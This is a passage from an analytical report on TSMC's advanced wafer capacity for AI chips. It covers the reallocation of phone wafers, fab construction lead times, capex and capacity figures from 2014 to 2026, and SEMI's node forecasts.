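| Growth in AI wafers, per year | Yearly growth factor of AI share | Years from 12% to 100% | Years from 60% to 100% |
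|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.17 | 13.8 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.33 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 1.50 | 5.2 | 1.3 |

The 20 percent growth in the total is an assumption for the example, and faster growth would delay the date. A 100 percent share is unrealistic because phones, PCs and other servers will keep some wafers. If the practical limit is 80 percent, then in the 60 percent row AI reaches it about nine months before it would reach 100 percent, whatever the starting share.

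Starting from a 12 percent share in 2025, AI would use every advanced wafer by about 2032, but it would probably reach that point sooner. If advanced production grew 20 percent in 2026, to about 4.6 million wafers, AI's 1.2 million 3nm wafers alone would be about a quarter of the total. At the same growth rates, that share would reach 100 percent in just under five years, by about 2031. The limit is much closer for 3nm wafers. If AI does use 86 percent of 3nm output in 2027, taking the rest would give it only 16 percent more wafers, as a one-time gain.

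Once AI's share of advanced wafers stops rising, AI wafers can grow only as fast as advanced wafers overall. In the example, their growth falls from 60 to 20 percent a year. If compute per wafer rises 1.35x a year, the long-run rate used earlier, growth in new AI compute falls from 2.16x to 1.62x a year. The slowdown may be gradual, because the other customers who remain are likely to be those willing to pay most to keep their wafers.

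### What phones can still give up

Phones are the largest remaining source of 3nm wafers for AI chips, using about 437,000 in 2026 by Chiam and colleagues' estimate. Moving 5 percent of these wafers to AI would be enough for about 0.1 million more Rubin GPUs or 0.3 million more of Google's TPU v7 chips. Moving 25 percent would be enough for about 0.7 million more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs, if memory and packaging were also available for them.

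A quarter of the phone wafers, about 109,000, would be enough for 2 gigawatts of Rubin systems at Patel's ratio of 55,000 3nm wafers per gigawatt. Patel expected the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. Even if AI took all 437,000 phone wafers, its supply of 3nm wafers would rise by only about 36 percent, which would cover about eight months of growth at 60 percent a year.

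Smartphone shipments fell 22 percent in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, the largest drop on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). IDC blames memory costs, which had risen about 350 percent in a year, and expects no recovery before 2028. Counterpoint Research forecasts that shipments will fall 13.9 percent in 2026 and another 6 percent in 2027, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026). In March, Patel had expected a much larger drop for 2026, from about 1.1 billion phones to 800 million.

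A given percentage fall in phone sales frees up a smaller percentage of the 3nm wafers used for phones. The 3nm phone chips that Chiam and colleagues list go mainly into expensive models, such as iPhones, but Patel expects most of the lost sales to be cheap and mid-range phones. Memory is a larger part of the cost of a cheap phone, and its maker has less profit to absorb higher memory prices. IDC found that Apple and Samsung were gaining share as the market shrank.

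TSMC's sales suggest that its phone customers have mostly missed out on growth rather than lost existing supply. Phones brought in 30 percent of its $33.1 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*, and 21 percent of $46.7 billion a year later, according to TSMC's figures in 张's report. That is a little under $10 billion in each quarter. Over the same period, revenue from what TSMC calls high-performance computing rose from about $19 billion to $32 billion, but that category includes PC and ordinary server processors as well as AI chips. Because wafer prices rose, flat phone revenue probably means somewhat fewer wafers for phones.

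The fall in phone and PC sales could help memory supply more. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent cut in consumer devices would free DRAM equal to nearly 80 percent of the bits in 2026's HBM demand. But HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit, so the freed wafers would meet only about 27 percent of that year's HBM demand. They expected consumer shipments to fall by only 10 to 15 percent, and thought memory makers had already planned for that drop.

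Patel says that phones and PCs have almost no more capacity to give up, which is more pessimistic than the reallocation example. Chen reports that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced allocation, which supports the view that Apple will keep a good part of its wafers. TSMC also has reasons to keep a mix of customers. Chiam and colleagues say it gives AI customers priority over consumer electronics, but Patel says it prefers to supply Amazon's ordinary server processors before Amazon's AI chips, because demand for the processors is steadier. When AI data centres use those processors, the wafers they are made from count towards AI's share without adding any AI accelerators.

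### Newer and older nodes

Some of the phone chips leaving 3nm are moving to 2nm. Phone chip designers made that move in 2026 mainly because the 3nm lines were crowded, according to Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs*. The move frees 3nm wafers for AI, but the phone chips still use advanced wafers, so AI's share of 3nm overstates its share of all advanced wafers. 2nm wafers accounted for only 8 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but TSMC expects to more than double its yearly 2nm capacity in 2027.

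AI chips can also grow on a second node, 2nm, where they start from a small share. Patel estimates that Apple has most of the 2nm output in 2026 and close to half in 2027, after which its share falls sharply. AI companies can't take those wafers at short notice, because designing a chip for a new node takes more than a year. But AI chips for 2nm are already on the way. Patel says that an AI chip, not an iPhone processor, will be the first product on A16, a variant of 2nm. Liu (2026) reports in *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy* that by September 2026 the 2nm shortage was bad enough that phone chip designers might have to keep splitting their products between nodes through 2027.

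AI chips can also stay on older nodes. Blackwell will still ship in larger numbers than Rubin in 2026, which keeps some AI demand off the 3nm lines. However, TSMC is converting 5nm equipment to make 3nm wafers. This gives AI chips more 3nm capacity but reduces 5nm output, which may otherwise have included AI chips.

The 7nm lines are a larger untapped source. In the interview with Patel, the host suggested TSMC might have as much 7nm capacity as 3nm, and that a modern AI chip made at 7nm might lose only about half the performance per wafer. Patel thought the loss would be much greater. Large AI models run across many chips, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip but at about one terabyte a second between chips. An older node fits less computing onto each chip, so more data has to cross the slow links.

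Patel said that Blackwell runs some large models with about 20 times the throughput of Nvidia's previous generation at the same response speed. Its raw computing speed is only two or three times as high, and both generations use the same family of nodes. Much of the gain comes from better networking, some of which a new 7nm chip could copy. Patel thinks AI companies might still turn to 7nm if they need compute desperately enough to accept the extra cost and power use.

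## How fab spending becomes wafer capacity

AI chips will soon take most of TSMC's 3nm output, so further growth has to come mainly from new capacity, which is slow to arrive. In January 2026 C.C. Wei said that the year's capex, the largest in TSMC's history, would add "almost none" to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027. The spending was meant to increase supply in 2028 and 2029.

### From building site to finished wafers

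A new fab starts with a forecast of demand. Customers need years to design a chip for an advanced node, so TSMC begins planning with them at least two to three years ahead. Some customers also help pay for the capacity. In the second half of 2021, TSMC collected $6.7 billion in advance from customers who wanted more capacity than it had planned to build, according to *TSMC Throws Down a $40B-$44B Gauntlet, Far Surpassing Intel And Samsung* (Patel, 2022).

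The company then needs land, power and permits. Permits can take longer than construction. According to Epoch AI, American fabs took about two and a half years to build on average between 2010 and 2020. Federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle now.

Builders put up the outer shell first and then fit out the cleanroom, the hall where the machines stand. Filters keep its air almost free of dust, because a single particle can ruin a chip. The chipmaker orders the machines well before the cleanroom is ready, because they take an estimated 12 to 18 months to arrive, according to Epoch AI. Engineers install the machines and then qualify the line by running test wafers until the results are good enough for customers. The last stage is the ramp, when the fab processes more wafers each month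 as more machines come into use and yields improve.

On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp. Full output therefore comes three to five years after work begins. Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits. For A14, the node after 2nm, TSMC gives five to seven years because it also counts process development.

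Equipment makes up about 80 percent of a fab's initial cost, according to *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022). The building is only about a fifth of the cost, but it accounts for much of the wait for a new fab. A chipmaker can therefore build cleanrooms early at modest cost and put off the larger spending on machines. But if it has too few cleanrooms, buying more machines won't add capacity.

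| TSMC fab | Node | Plan announced | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Fab 18 | 5nm | Early 2018 | By early 2020 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3nm | Late 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, new fab | 3nm | April 2026 | First half of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | 3nm | October 2026 | First half of 2028 |

The gap between announcement and production ranges from about one year to almost five, partly because TSMC announces fabs at different stages of the work. In Arizona, it had finished the building by January 2026 and planned to install the tools that year. It now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than it previously expected, according to 张's report of the October call. That would be at least 18 months after the building was finished.

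Liu also reports an additional Tainan fab in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. It looks much quicker, with production due only 15 to 20 months after the announcement, which is less time than TSMC usually takes for construction alone. Probably the work had already started, or TSMC reassigned a building it had meant for another purpose, as it has done in Japan. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC first planned its second Kumamoto fab for 6nm and 7nm chips, then considered 4nm, and now intends to make 3nm chips there from 2028.

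### What the budget pays for

TSMC plans to spend 70 to 80 percent of its 2026 capex on advanced processes. About 10 percent is for specialty processes, such as those for image sensors and car chips, and 10 to 20 percent is for packaging, testing, mask making (masks are the patterned plates used in lithography) and other items. At the midpoint of the $60–64 billion budget, $43–50 billion would go to advanced processes. The total budget is therefore 25 to 43 percent higher than TSMC's planned spending on advanced wafers.

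The overstatement matters less for growth rates, because the share of spending that goes to advanced nodes has been fairly stable. In 2022 TSMC also planned to put 70 to 80 percent into advanced nodes, with about 10 percent for packaging and masks and 10 to 20 percent for specialty and older processes, as Patel reported at the time. The advanced share was roughly 70 percent for 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. But the range is wide enough that a rise from 70 to 80 percent in a single year would increase spending on advanced nodes by 14 percent even if total spending stayed flat.

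Packaging has taken a larger share of capex. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in January that packaging used to get less than 10 percent of the company's capex. That money helps turn wafers into AI chips but adds no wafer capacity.

Even within the advanced share, some spending doesn't add capacity on the nodes that customers use today. TSMC has started preparing capacity for A14, which won't reach volume production until 2028, and is paying for buildings that it will fill with machines later.

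TSMC's announced investment totals for particular sites are a poor guide to its yearly spending. In July 2026 it added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said this probably meant four or more extra fabs, including packaging plants, but gave no timetable, saying it would depend on the market.

### The cost of 1,000 wafers a month

The usual way to compare fabs is to divide the initial cost by the monthly capacity. DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade publication, estimated that a fab for 50,000 wafers a month cost $2.4 billion at 90nm and $6 billion at 28nm, according to TechPowerUp. For 5nm, Patel and Ahmad estimate that the first three phases of TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan cost about $17 billion for 80,000 wafers a month.

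TechPowerUp puts TSMC's 3nm fab in Tainan at $19.5 billion for 55,000 wafers a month. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) estimates $20 billion for about 50,000 wafers a month at 3nm, and $28 billion for the same capacity at 2nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*.

| Node | Initial cost | Wafers a month | Cost per 1,000 wafers a month | Cost per wafer a year |
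|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | $6 billion | 50,000 | $120 million | $10,000 |
| 5nm | $17 billion | 80,000 | $213 million | $17,700 |
| 3nm, Tainan | $19.5 billion | 55,000 | $355 million | $29,500 |
| 3nm, IBS | $20 billion | 50,000 | $400 million | $33,300 |
| 2nm, IBS | $28 billion | 50,000 | $560 million | $46,700 |

The last column shows the capex needed to add capacity for one more wafer every year, not the cost of making a single wafer. The 7nm node came between 28nm and 5nm, so adding capacity for 1,000 wafers a month at 7nm probably cost between $120 million and $213 million.

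These figures mix company announcements with consultants' estimates, so the increase from one row to the next is only approximate. TSMC's Arizona site offers a check, because Patel and Ahmad could compare two nodes there. They put the first fab at $12–13 billion for 20,000 5nm wafers a month. That left $27–28 billion of the $40 billion then planned for 30,000 3nm wafers:

5nm: $12–13 billion ÷ 20,000 = $600–650 million per 1,000

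3nm: $27–28 billion ÷ 30,000 = $900–930 million per 1,000

The increase from 5nm to 3nm is 38 to 55 percent. Applied to the Tainan 5nm cost, it gives about $290–330 million for 3nm, somewhat less than the estimates in the table. The IBS figures imply another 40 percent increase from 3nm to 2nm. TSMC doesn't publish its own numbers but says that capacity costs "substantially" more at 2nm than at 3nm, and that A14 will cost more still.

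At IBS's estimated cost, the $43–50 billion that TSMC is putting into advanced processes in 2026 would pay for capacity of about 78,000 to 89,000 2nm wafers a month. At the old 5nm cost, the same money would have paid for more than 200,000. TSMC will probably add less capacity than the 2nm estimate, because some of the budget goes to A14 and to replacing or upgrading existing equipment.

### Why newer nodes cost more

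When a process has more steps, a fab needs more machines to make the same number of wafers. If the number of EUV layers doubles, for example, a given set of EUV machines can handle only about half as many wafers. Patel and Ahmad count about 25 EUV layers in TSMC's first 3nm process, almost double the number at 5nm. TSMC cut this to 19 in N3E, the version it designed for wider use, by relaxing some of the finest patterns. That made the wafers cheaper but slightly reduced transistor density.

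Lithography probably explains less of the increase at 2nm. In 2022 Patel expected lithography's share of equipment spending to stop rising after 3nm, with more money going to deposition, etching and inspection machines. The 2nm node also introduced nanosheet transistors, in which the gate wraps around thin stacked sheets of silicon. Fabs form those sheets largely by depositing and etching layers.

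Chipmaking tools are also getting more expensive. TSMC says 2nm capacity costs more mainly because of tool prices and process complexity. Huang said the company's price increases in the last few years had only just covered inflation in equipment, materials and labour.

Building abroad adds to the cost, but less than some comparisons suggest. The first Arizona fab's cost of $600 million per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity is almost three times the figure for Fab 18 in Tainan, but Patel and Ahmad point out that the Arizona figure covers all spending from 2021 to 2029, while the Tainan figure covers only the initial construction and equipment. Machines cost about the same everywhere, so if they make up 80 percent of a fab's total cost, a building that costs twice as much abroad raises the total by only 20 percent.

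Running costs also differ. In October, TSMC expected new overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points a year over the next several years.

A newer wafer also holds more transistors, which partly makes up for its higher cost. Patel and Ahmad estimate that a typical chip design fits about 1.3 times as many transistors in the same area on N3E as on 5nm. Capacity cost 38 to 55 percent more per wafer, so a dollar of capex bought capacity for 6 to 16 percent fewer transistors. Designs that benefited more from the new process could still get more transistors per dollar. For a typical design, the loss is much smaller than the fall in wafers per dollar, so a forecast that counts only wafers makes the newer node look worse for AI compute than it is.

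### More wafers from existing fabs

TSMC can run its existing fabs above their rated capacity because the rating allows for some downtime and inefficiency. Chiam and colleagues expected 3nm utilisation to pass 100 percent in the second half of 2026.

Wei said in January that using AI in TSMC's own fabs could raise productivity by 1 or 2 percent at no cost to the company. On 3nm capacity of about 167,000 wafers a month, that would be 1,700 to 3,300 more wafers a month. Building that much new capacity would cost roughly $0.7–1.3 billion at the IBS estimate.

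TSMC is converting 5nm tools to 3nm at Fab 18 in Tainan, where the first three phases make 5nm wafers and the next three make 3nm. Many of the machines can serve either node. But if EUV machines are the limit, a line built for 5nm wafers with about 13 EUV layers can process only about two-thirds as many 3nm wafers with 19.

Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC is also moving some process layers to other fabs. The upper wiring on a chip is much coarser than the transistors, so older equipment can make some of it, which frees the newer machines for the finest layers. TSMC describes flexible support between its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines but hasn't said how many wafers this adds.

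Together these measures may add a lot of capacity. According to *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), which draws on Taiwanese press reports, TSMC planned to raise 3nm capacity from 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026. None of the new 3nm fabs opens before 2027, so the whole increase of about 44 percent has to come from existing sites. Some of it will come from new machines in cleanroom space that was still free. TechNode's figure of 160,000–175,000 for the second quarter suggests that TSMC had made most of the increase by the middle of the year.

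TSMC's revenue suggests this hasn't reduced 5nm production much so far. Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, its total revenue rose from $33.7 billion to $46.7 billion. The 3nm share of wafer revenue rose from 28 to 33 percent, while the 5nm share fell from 35 to 28 percent. If wafers were a constant share of total revenue, 3nm revenue grew by about 63 percent and 5nm revenue by about 11 percent. Higher prices account for some of both increases, so 5nm wafer output may have been roughly flat.

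### The cleanroom shortage of 2026

These measures became urgent because TSMC had run out of cleanroom space for new machines, which Chiam and colleagues identify as the cause of the 3nm shortage. They note that the AI building boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. Cleanroom space due to be ready in 2026 had to be under construction in 2023 or 2024, when the company was spending less than at that peak.

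TSMC's usual planning probably made the shortage worse. It normally stops adding capacity to a node once the node reaches its target, and it gives the newest node priority for land in Taiwan, since that node needs to be close to TSMC's research staff. New space in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung therefore went to 2nm just as AI chip designers were moving to 3nm. In April 2026 TSMC broke with this practice by announcing three new 3nm fabs, in Tainan, Arizona and Japan. It is also closing two old fabs that process 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, and will use the space to support leading-edge production.

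Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for two years. By June, lead times for its 3nm wafers had passed one year (Tsai, 2026, *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year*). Samsung offers limited relief in the meantime. Tsai reports that Samsung's foundry business aims for a turnaround in 2028, which depends on large new orders and on its plant in Taylor, Texas, running smoothly.

More cleanrooms may not be enough to end the shortage. Wei said in April that TSMC was trying to speed up both construction and tool deliveries. In July the company expected no bottlenecks in its expansion, but by October it described equipment supply as tight. EUV machines are one possible limit.

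### What is already decided for 2027 and 2028

If TSMC approved a fab in December 2026 and built it from scratch, production would start between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. Full output would take another year or two. Capacity in 2027, and nearly all of it in 2028, therefore has to come from fabs that exist or are already under way. TSMC can still decide how fast it installs machines and which nodes they serve, but it has little time left to add buildings.

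정 reports that TSMC plans for 210,000 3nm wafers and 110,000 2nm wafers a month in mid-2027. The 2nm figure is only 22 percent above the 90,000 planned for the end of 2026. That is still consistent with TSMC's forecast that yearly 2nm capacity will more than double, because volume production began only in late 2025 and average capacity in 2026 was far below the year-end figure.

A rough calculation shows the effect on yearly supply. It assumes that capacity rises steadily between the reported dates, that 2nm started 2026 near zero, and that nothing grows in the second half of 2027:

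| | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3nm wafers | 1.83 million | 2.43 million | 33% |
| 2nm wafers | 0.54 million | 1.26 million | 133% |
| Both | 2.37 million | 3.69 million | 56% |

Total advanced wafer production will grow more slowly because 5nm isn't expanding. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.4 million 5nm and 3nm wafers at TSMC in 2025 implies about 2.15 million at 5nm, given the revenue shares and wafer prices. If 5nm production stays at that level, the total for the three nodes grows 29 percent, from about 4.5 million to 5.8 million. Converting more 5nm tools would reduce this figure, while new fabs that open in the second half of the year would raise it a little.

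The 29 percent comes largely from money that TSMC spent before 2026. The larger 2026 budget should matter more from 2028, when the first new Tainan fab and the second Arizona fab will be partway through their ramps. The additional Tainan fab and the Kumamoto fab won't start production until 2028, so most of their wafers will come in 2029 or later.

### Whether longer lead times slow compute growth

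Epoch AI argues that these delays will slow the growth of AI compute as projects get larger. Investors don't know what return a much larger cluster will bring, so they scale up in steps and wait for the results of each step before paying for the next. Each step also takes longer than the last because it requires a new kind of construction.

An AI company can buy up to $1 billion of GPUs with a lead time of about six months. If it spends about $3 billion, it also needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years. An investment of $30 billion requires major fab upgrades, which take about two years, and $300 billion may require new fabs, which take four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute.

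Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which it estimates had more than $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2x a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to push the date to about 2035. Growth from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a little less than two tenfold steps, so one extra year per step would delay the cluster by only about two years. Epoch AI gets a five-year delay because it assumes delays accumulate as the scale increases. It also accepts that the effect might be only half as large as it estimates.

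The best reply is that a long lead time doesn't by itself reduce growth. If fab orders grow 30 percent a year and every fab takes three years, new capacity also grows 30 percent a year, three years behind the orders. Growth slows only while the lead time is getting longer. Suppose it lengthens from two years to four over a six-year period. The capacity delivered in those six years then reflects only four years of growth in orders:

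1.3^(4/6) ≈ 1.19

Growth falls to 19 percent a year during that period and returns to 30 percent once the lead time stops rising.

This reply assumes that chipmakers order the next fabs before they know how the last ones have paid off. Epoch AI rejects that assumption, citing Sam Altman's attempt in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, which investors and chipmakers met with disbelief. TSMC's spending in those years supports Epoch AI's view, since the company didn't build enough to meet demand in 2026.

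TSMC's behaviour since then supports the reply. It is building almost 20 factories, and it bases its plans on customers' product schedules and its own checks of data-centre construction and power supply, without waiting for AI companies to show a return on the chips those factories will make. Because TSMC builds for many customers, the fabs an AI company needs may already be under construction when it places its order. Lead times are therefore likely to do the most harm when demand exceeds what chipmakers planned for, as it did in 2026.

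## Capital spending and wafer capacity since 2014

A fab takes years to build and fill, so one year's capex is a poor guide to that year's capacity. TSMC has published both figures for more than a decade, long enough to compare its spending with the capacity that followed. Between 2014 and 2026, its yearly capex rises more than sixfold, while its capacity roughly doubles.

### TSMC's record year by year

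TSMC gives its capacity as a range one million wafers wide, along with a growth rate in whole percentages. The ranges alone can hide a full year of growth. For example, TSMC put its capacity at 16–17 million wafers in both 2023 and 2024, although it grew by 6 percent between the two years. That is possible only if capacity was near the bottom of the range in 2023 and near the top in 2024:

16.0 million × 1.06 ≈ 17.0 million

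Capacity had also grown by 6 percent in 2023, so it must have been about 15.1 million wafers in 2022. For the years up to 2021, the table below starts from the 8.2 million wafers TSMC reported for 2014 and applies the growth rates in its annual reports. The results agree with the ranges in those reports.

Most of the capex figures come from earnings calls. In January 2026 TSMC gave capex totals of $101 billion for 2023–2025 and $167 billion for 2021–2025. Subtracting the other years' capex from these totals gives about $30 billion for 2023 and $36 billion for 2022. The capex figures for 2014, 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020 and the shipment figures for 2022 and 2023 are approximate. The 2021 growth rate and all of the 2026 row are TSMC's plans.

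| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Capacity (million wafers) | Capacity growth | Wafers shipped (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 12% | 8.3 |
| 2015 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 12% | 8.8 |
| 2016 | 10 | 10.1 | 10% | 9.6 |
| 2017 | 11 | 11.1 | 10% | 10.5 |
| 2018 | 10.5 | 12.0 | 8% | 10.8 |
| 2019 | 15 | 12.2 | 2% | 10.1 |
| 2020 | 17 | 13.0 | 6% | 12.4 |
| 2021 | 30 | 13.5 | 4% | 14.2 |
| 2022 | 36 | 15.1 | 12% | 15 |
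| 2023 | 30.3 | 16.0 | 6% | 12 |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 17.0 | 6% | 12.9 |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 17.5 | 3% | 15.0 |
| 2026 | 60–64 | 17.5 | 0% | 16–17 |

TSMC's capacity plans have been much more reliable than its capex budgets. It planned to increase capacity by 9 percent in 2018, 5 percent in 2020 and 4 percent in 2025, and the actual increases were 8, 6 and 3 percent. The plans change little in the final year because most of the machines are already on order or in the building.

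Spending is easier to change. TSMC planned to spend $11.5–12 billion in 2015 but spent only $8.1 billion, according to Statementdog's transcript of TSMC's earnings call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2015 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC began 2019 with a budget of $10–11 billion but spent about $15 billion. Its 2026 budget rose from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion by July. In October, TSMC raised its sales forecast but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

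### From steady growth to the surge of 2026

From 2014 to 2018, TSMC spent $8–11 billion a year and added close to 1 million wafers of yearly capacity each year. Because these additions stayed about the same size while total capacity rose, capacity growth slowed from 12 percent to 8 percent a year. Capex was $10.5 billion in 2018, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2018 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

TSMC's capital spending then rose well before its capacity did. Spending reached about $15 billion in 2019 and $17 billion in 2020, but capacity grew by only 2 percent in the first year and 6 percent in the second. Demand was also weak in 2019, when TSMC produced 9–10 million wafers on lines that could process 12–13 million.

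TSMC's capital spending jumped during the pandemic, when demand for chips exceeded supply worldwide. It rose to $30 billion in 2021, according to the company's *Letter to Shareholders* for that year, and to about $36 billion in 2022. TSMC shipped 14.2 million wafers in 2021, about 5 percent more than its estimated capacity, partly by getting more out of its existing lines. Its capacity grew by about 12 percent in 2022, the fastest rate since 2015.

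In 2023 and 2024 TSMC held its capital spending to about $30 billion a year, after customers cut orders to use up their stocks of chips. Shipments fell by about a fifth in 2023. Capacity still grew by 6 percent each year, because equipment from the earlier boom was coming into use. By 2024 almost a quarter of TSMC's capacity was idle.

Capital spending rose 37 percent in 2025 and will rise another 52 percent in 2026 if TSMC spends the midpoint of its budget range. Yet total capacity barely grows in these two years, and almost all the additional wafers come from lines that were idle in 2024.

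From 2019 to 2025 TSMC spent about $28 billion a year, nearly three times its average for 2014–2018, but it added about 0.8 million wafers of capacity a year, slightly fewer than in the earlier period. This comparison understates a little what the later spending achieved, because the new wafers are on nodes that cost far more per wafer, some of the 2025 spending was for fabs that had not yet opened, and the additions are net of any older capacity that TSMC closed or converted.

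### How the growth rates depend on the years

The yearly growth rate of capex depends heavily on the start and end years. The rates below use the figures in the table above, with $62 billion for 2026.

| Period | Capex growth per year | Capacity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | 3% | 10% |
| 2014–2022 | 18% | 8% |
| 2014–2023 | 14% | 8% |
| 2015–2023 | 18% | 7% |
| 2020–2025 | 19% | 6% |
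| 2014–2026 | 17% | 7% |
| 2023–2026 | 27% | 3% |

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis covered 2014 to 2023 and found growth rates of about 15 percent for capex and 8 percent for wafer capacity, close to the figures here. Capex peaked in 2022 and fell in 2023. Capex growth rises to 18 percent if the period either ends in 2022 or starts in 2015, when capex was unusually low.

Fitting a trend through all ten years from 2014 to 2023 makes the result less dependent on the first and last years. On this trend, capital spending grew 18 to 19 percent a year and wafer capacity grew 7 percent.

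Capacity growth is much steadier than capex growth. Over periods of five years or more in the table, capacity growth stays between 6 and 8 percent, while capex growth ranges from 14 to 19 percent. Most of the uncertainty in any ratio of the two rates, including the elasticity of wafer production to capex, therefore comes from capex growth.

Comparing capex and capacity over the same years also ignores the delay between spending and production. If the delay is two years, capex from 2014 to 2021 should be compared with capacity from 2016 to 2023. Over those periods, capex grew by 18 percent a year and capacity by 7 percent. The delay matters most at the end of the series, because spending in 2025 and 2026 has had almost no time to add capacity. The 3 percent growth for 2023–2026 mostly reflects TSMC's restrained spending in 2023 and 2024, not the capacity its current budgets will add.

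### Advanced capacity inside a flat total

TSMC's annual reports don't break down its total capacity by node. They give the share of wafer revenue from "advanced" technologies, but the reported figures don't form a consistent long series because TSMC has changed the definition. It reported 54 percent for 2016, counting 28nm and newer, and 58 percent for 2020, counting 16nm and newer. Under the current definition, 7nm and newer, the share was 41 percent in 2020, 50 percent in 2021 and 74 percent in 2025.

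Based on the wafer estimates in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, TSMC's total capacity rose by about 5.5 million wafers between 2018 and 2025. The advanced 5nm and 3nm nodes accounted for more than 60 percent of that net growth. Neither was in volume production in 2018, and together they produced about 3.4 million wafers in 2025. This share excludes 7nm, which was new in 2018.

TSMC's advanced capacity is growing in 2026 while its total capacity stays flat. The press figures in the previous section imply that it will produce about 1.83 million 3nm wafers and 0.54 million 2nm wafers this year, up from about 1.28 million 3nm wafers and hardly any 2nm wafers in 2025. That is an increase of about 1.1 million wafers, but TSMC expects its total to remain at 17–18 million. If both sets of figures are right, TSMC must be removing a similar amount of other capacity, about 6 percent of the total.

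The conversion of 5nm tools and the closure of old fabs explain part of that. Timing may explain some of the rest. TSMC published its capacity plan early in the year, while the press figures date from September, so the plan may leave out some of the later increase at 3nm.

TSMC's revenue per wafer also reflects the shift to newer nodes. The company had expected to ship 7 to 13 percent more wafers in 2026, and it now forecasts 44 percent more revenue. Together, these forecasts imply that revenue per wafer will rise by roughly 30 percent in 2026. Higher prices, more packaging and the replacement of cheap wafers by expensive ones all contribute to the increase. Revenue per wafer had already risen from about $3,100 in 2016 to $8,100 in 2025.

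The growth of TSMC's total capacity understates recent growth in the supply of wafers for AI compute. Total capacity is still useful to compare with spending, because about a quarter of capex goes to things other than advanced processes, and because it is the only capacity figure TSMC has published for the whole period.

### SEMI's forecast for advanced capacity

SEMI (2025) forecast in June that industry-wide capacity at 7nm and newer nodes would grow by about 69 percent between 2024 and 2028, or 14 percent a year. That is twice the rate it forecast for all 300 mm capacity, which it expected to reach 11.1 million wafers a month in 2028.

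| Year | Capacity at 7nm and newer (wafers a month) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 850,000 | |
| 2025 | 982,000 | 15% |
| 2026 | 1,160,000 | 18% |
| 2028 | 1,400,000 | about 10% |

The last row gives the average yearly growth rate for 2027 and 2028. So SEMI expected growth to peak in 2026 and then slow, just as the largest increase in TSMC's spending should start to add capacity.

The forecast predates that increase. SEMI expected world spending on equipment for advanced processes to rise from $26 billion in 2024 to just over $50 billion in 2028, an average of 18 percent a year. It expected growth of 33 percent in 2025 and 21 percent in 2027. If spending grows at the same rate in 2026 as in 2028, it would reach about $38 billion in 2026.

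TSMC alone will probably spend about that much. It plans to spend $43–50 billion on advanced processes in 2026. If four-fifths of that goes to equipment, as in a new fab, its equipment spending will be $34–40 billion. SEMI's capacity figures for 2027 and 2028 are therefore probably too low, unless most of the extra money has gone to higher tool prices.

SEMI's growth rates are more useful than its capacity totals, which appear too high. Its figure of 982,000 wafers a month is 11.8 million a year, about three times the number of 5nm and 3nm wafers that Epoch AI estimates the world produced in 2025. SEMI also counts 7nm capacity and idle equipment. Even so, its figure equals two-thirds of TSMC's capacity on all nodes, which would leave Samsung, Intel and others with a much larger share of advanced capacity than would be expected from their sales.

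SEMI put capacity at 2nm and newer nodes at just under 200,000 wafers a month in 2025, rising to more than 500,000 by 2028. The 2025 figure is also open to doubt, because TSMC only began volume production of 2nm wafers in the last quarter of that year. The figure may include equipment that wasn't yet ready for production, or a good deal of capacity at other companies.

### The 3nm and 2nm ramps

The figures for individual nodes are newer but less official. The monthly capacities in the previous section come from 정, who cites Taiwan's United Daily News on plans that TSMC shared with its suppliers. TSMC has not published these figures. Under these plans, 3nm capacity would rise from 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027, an increase of about 70 percent in a year and a half.

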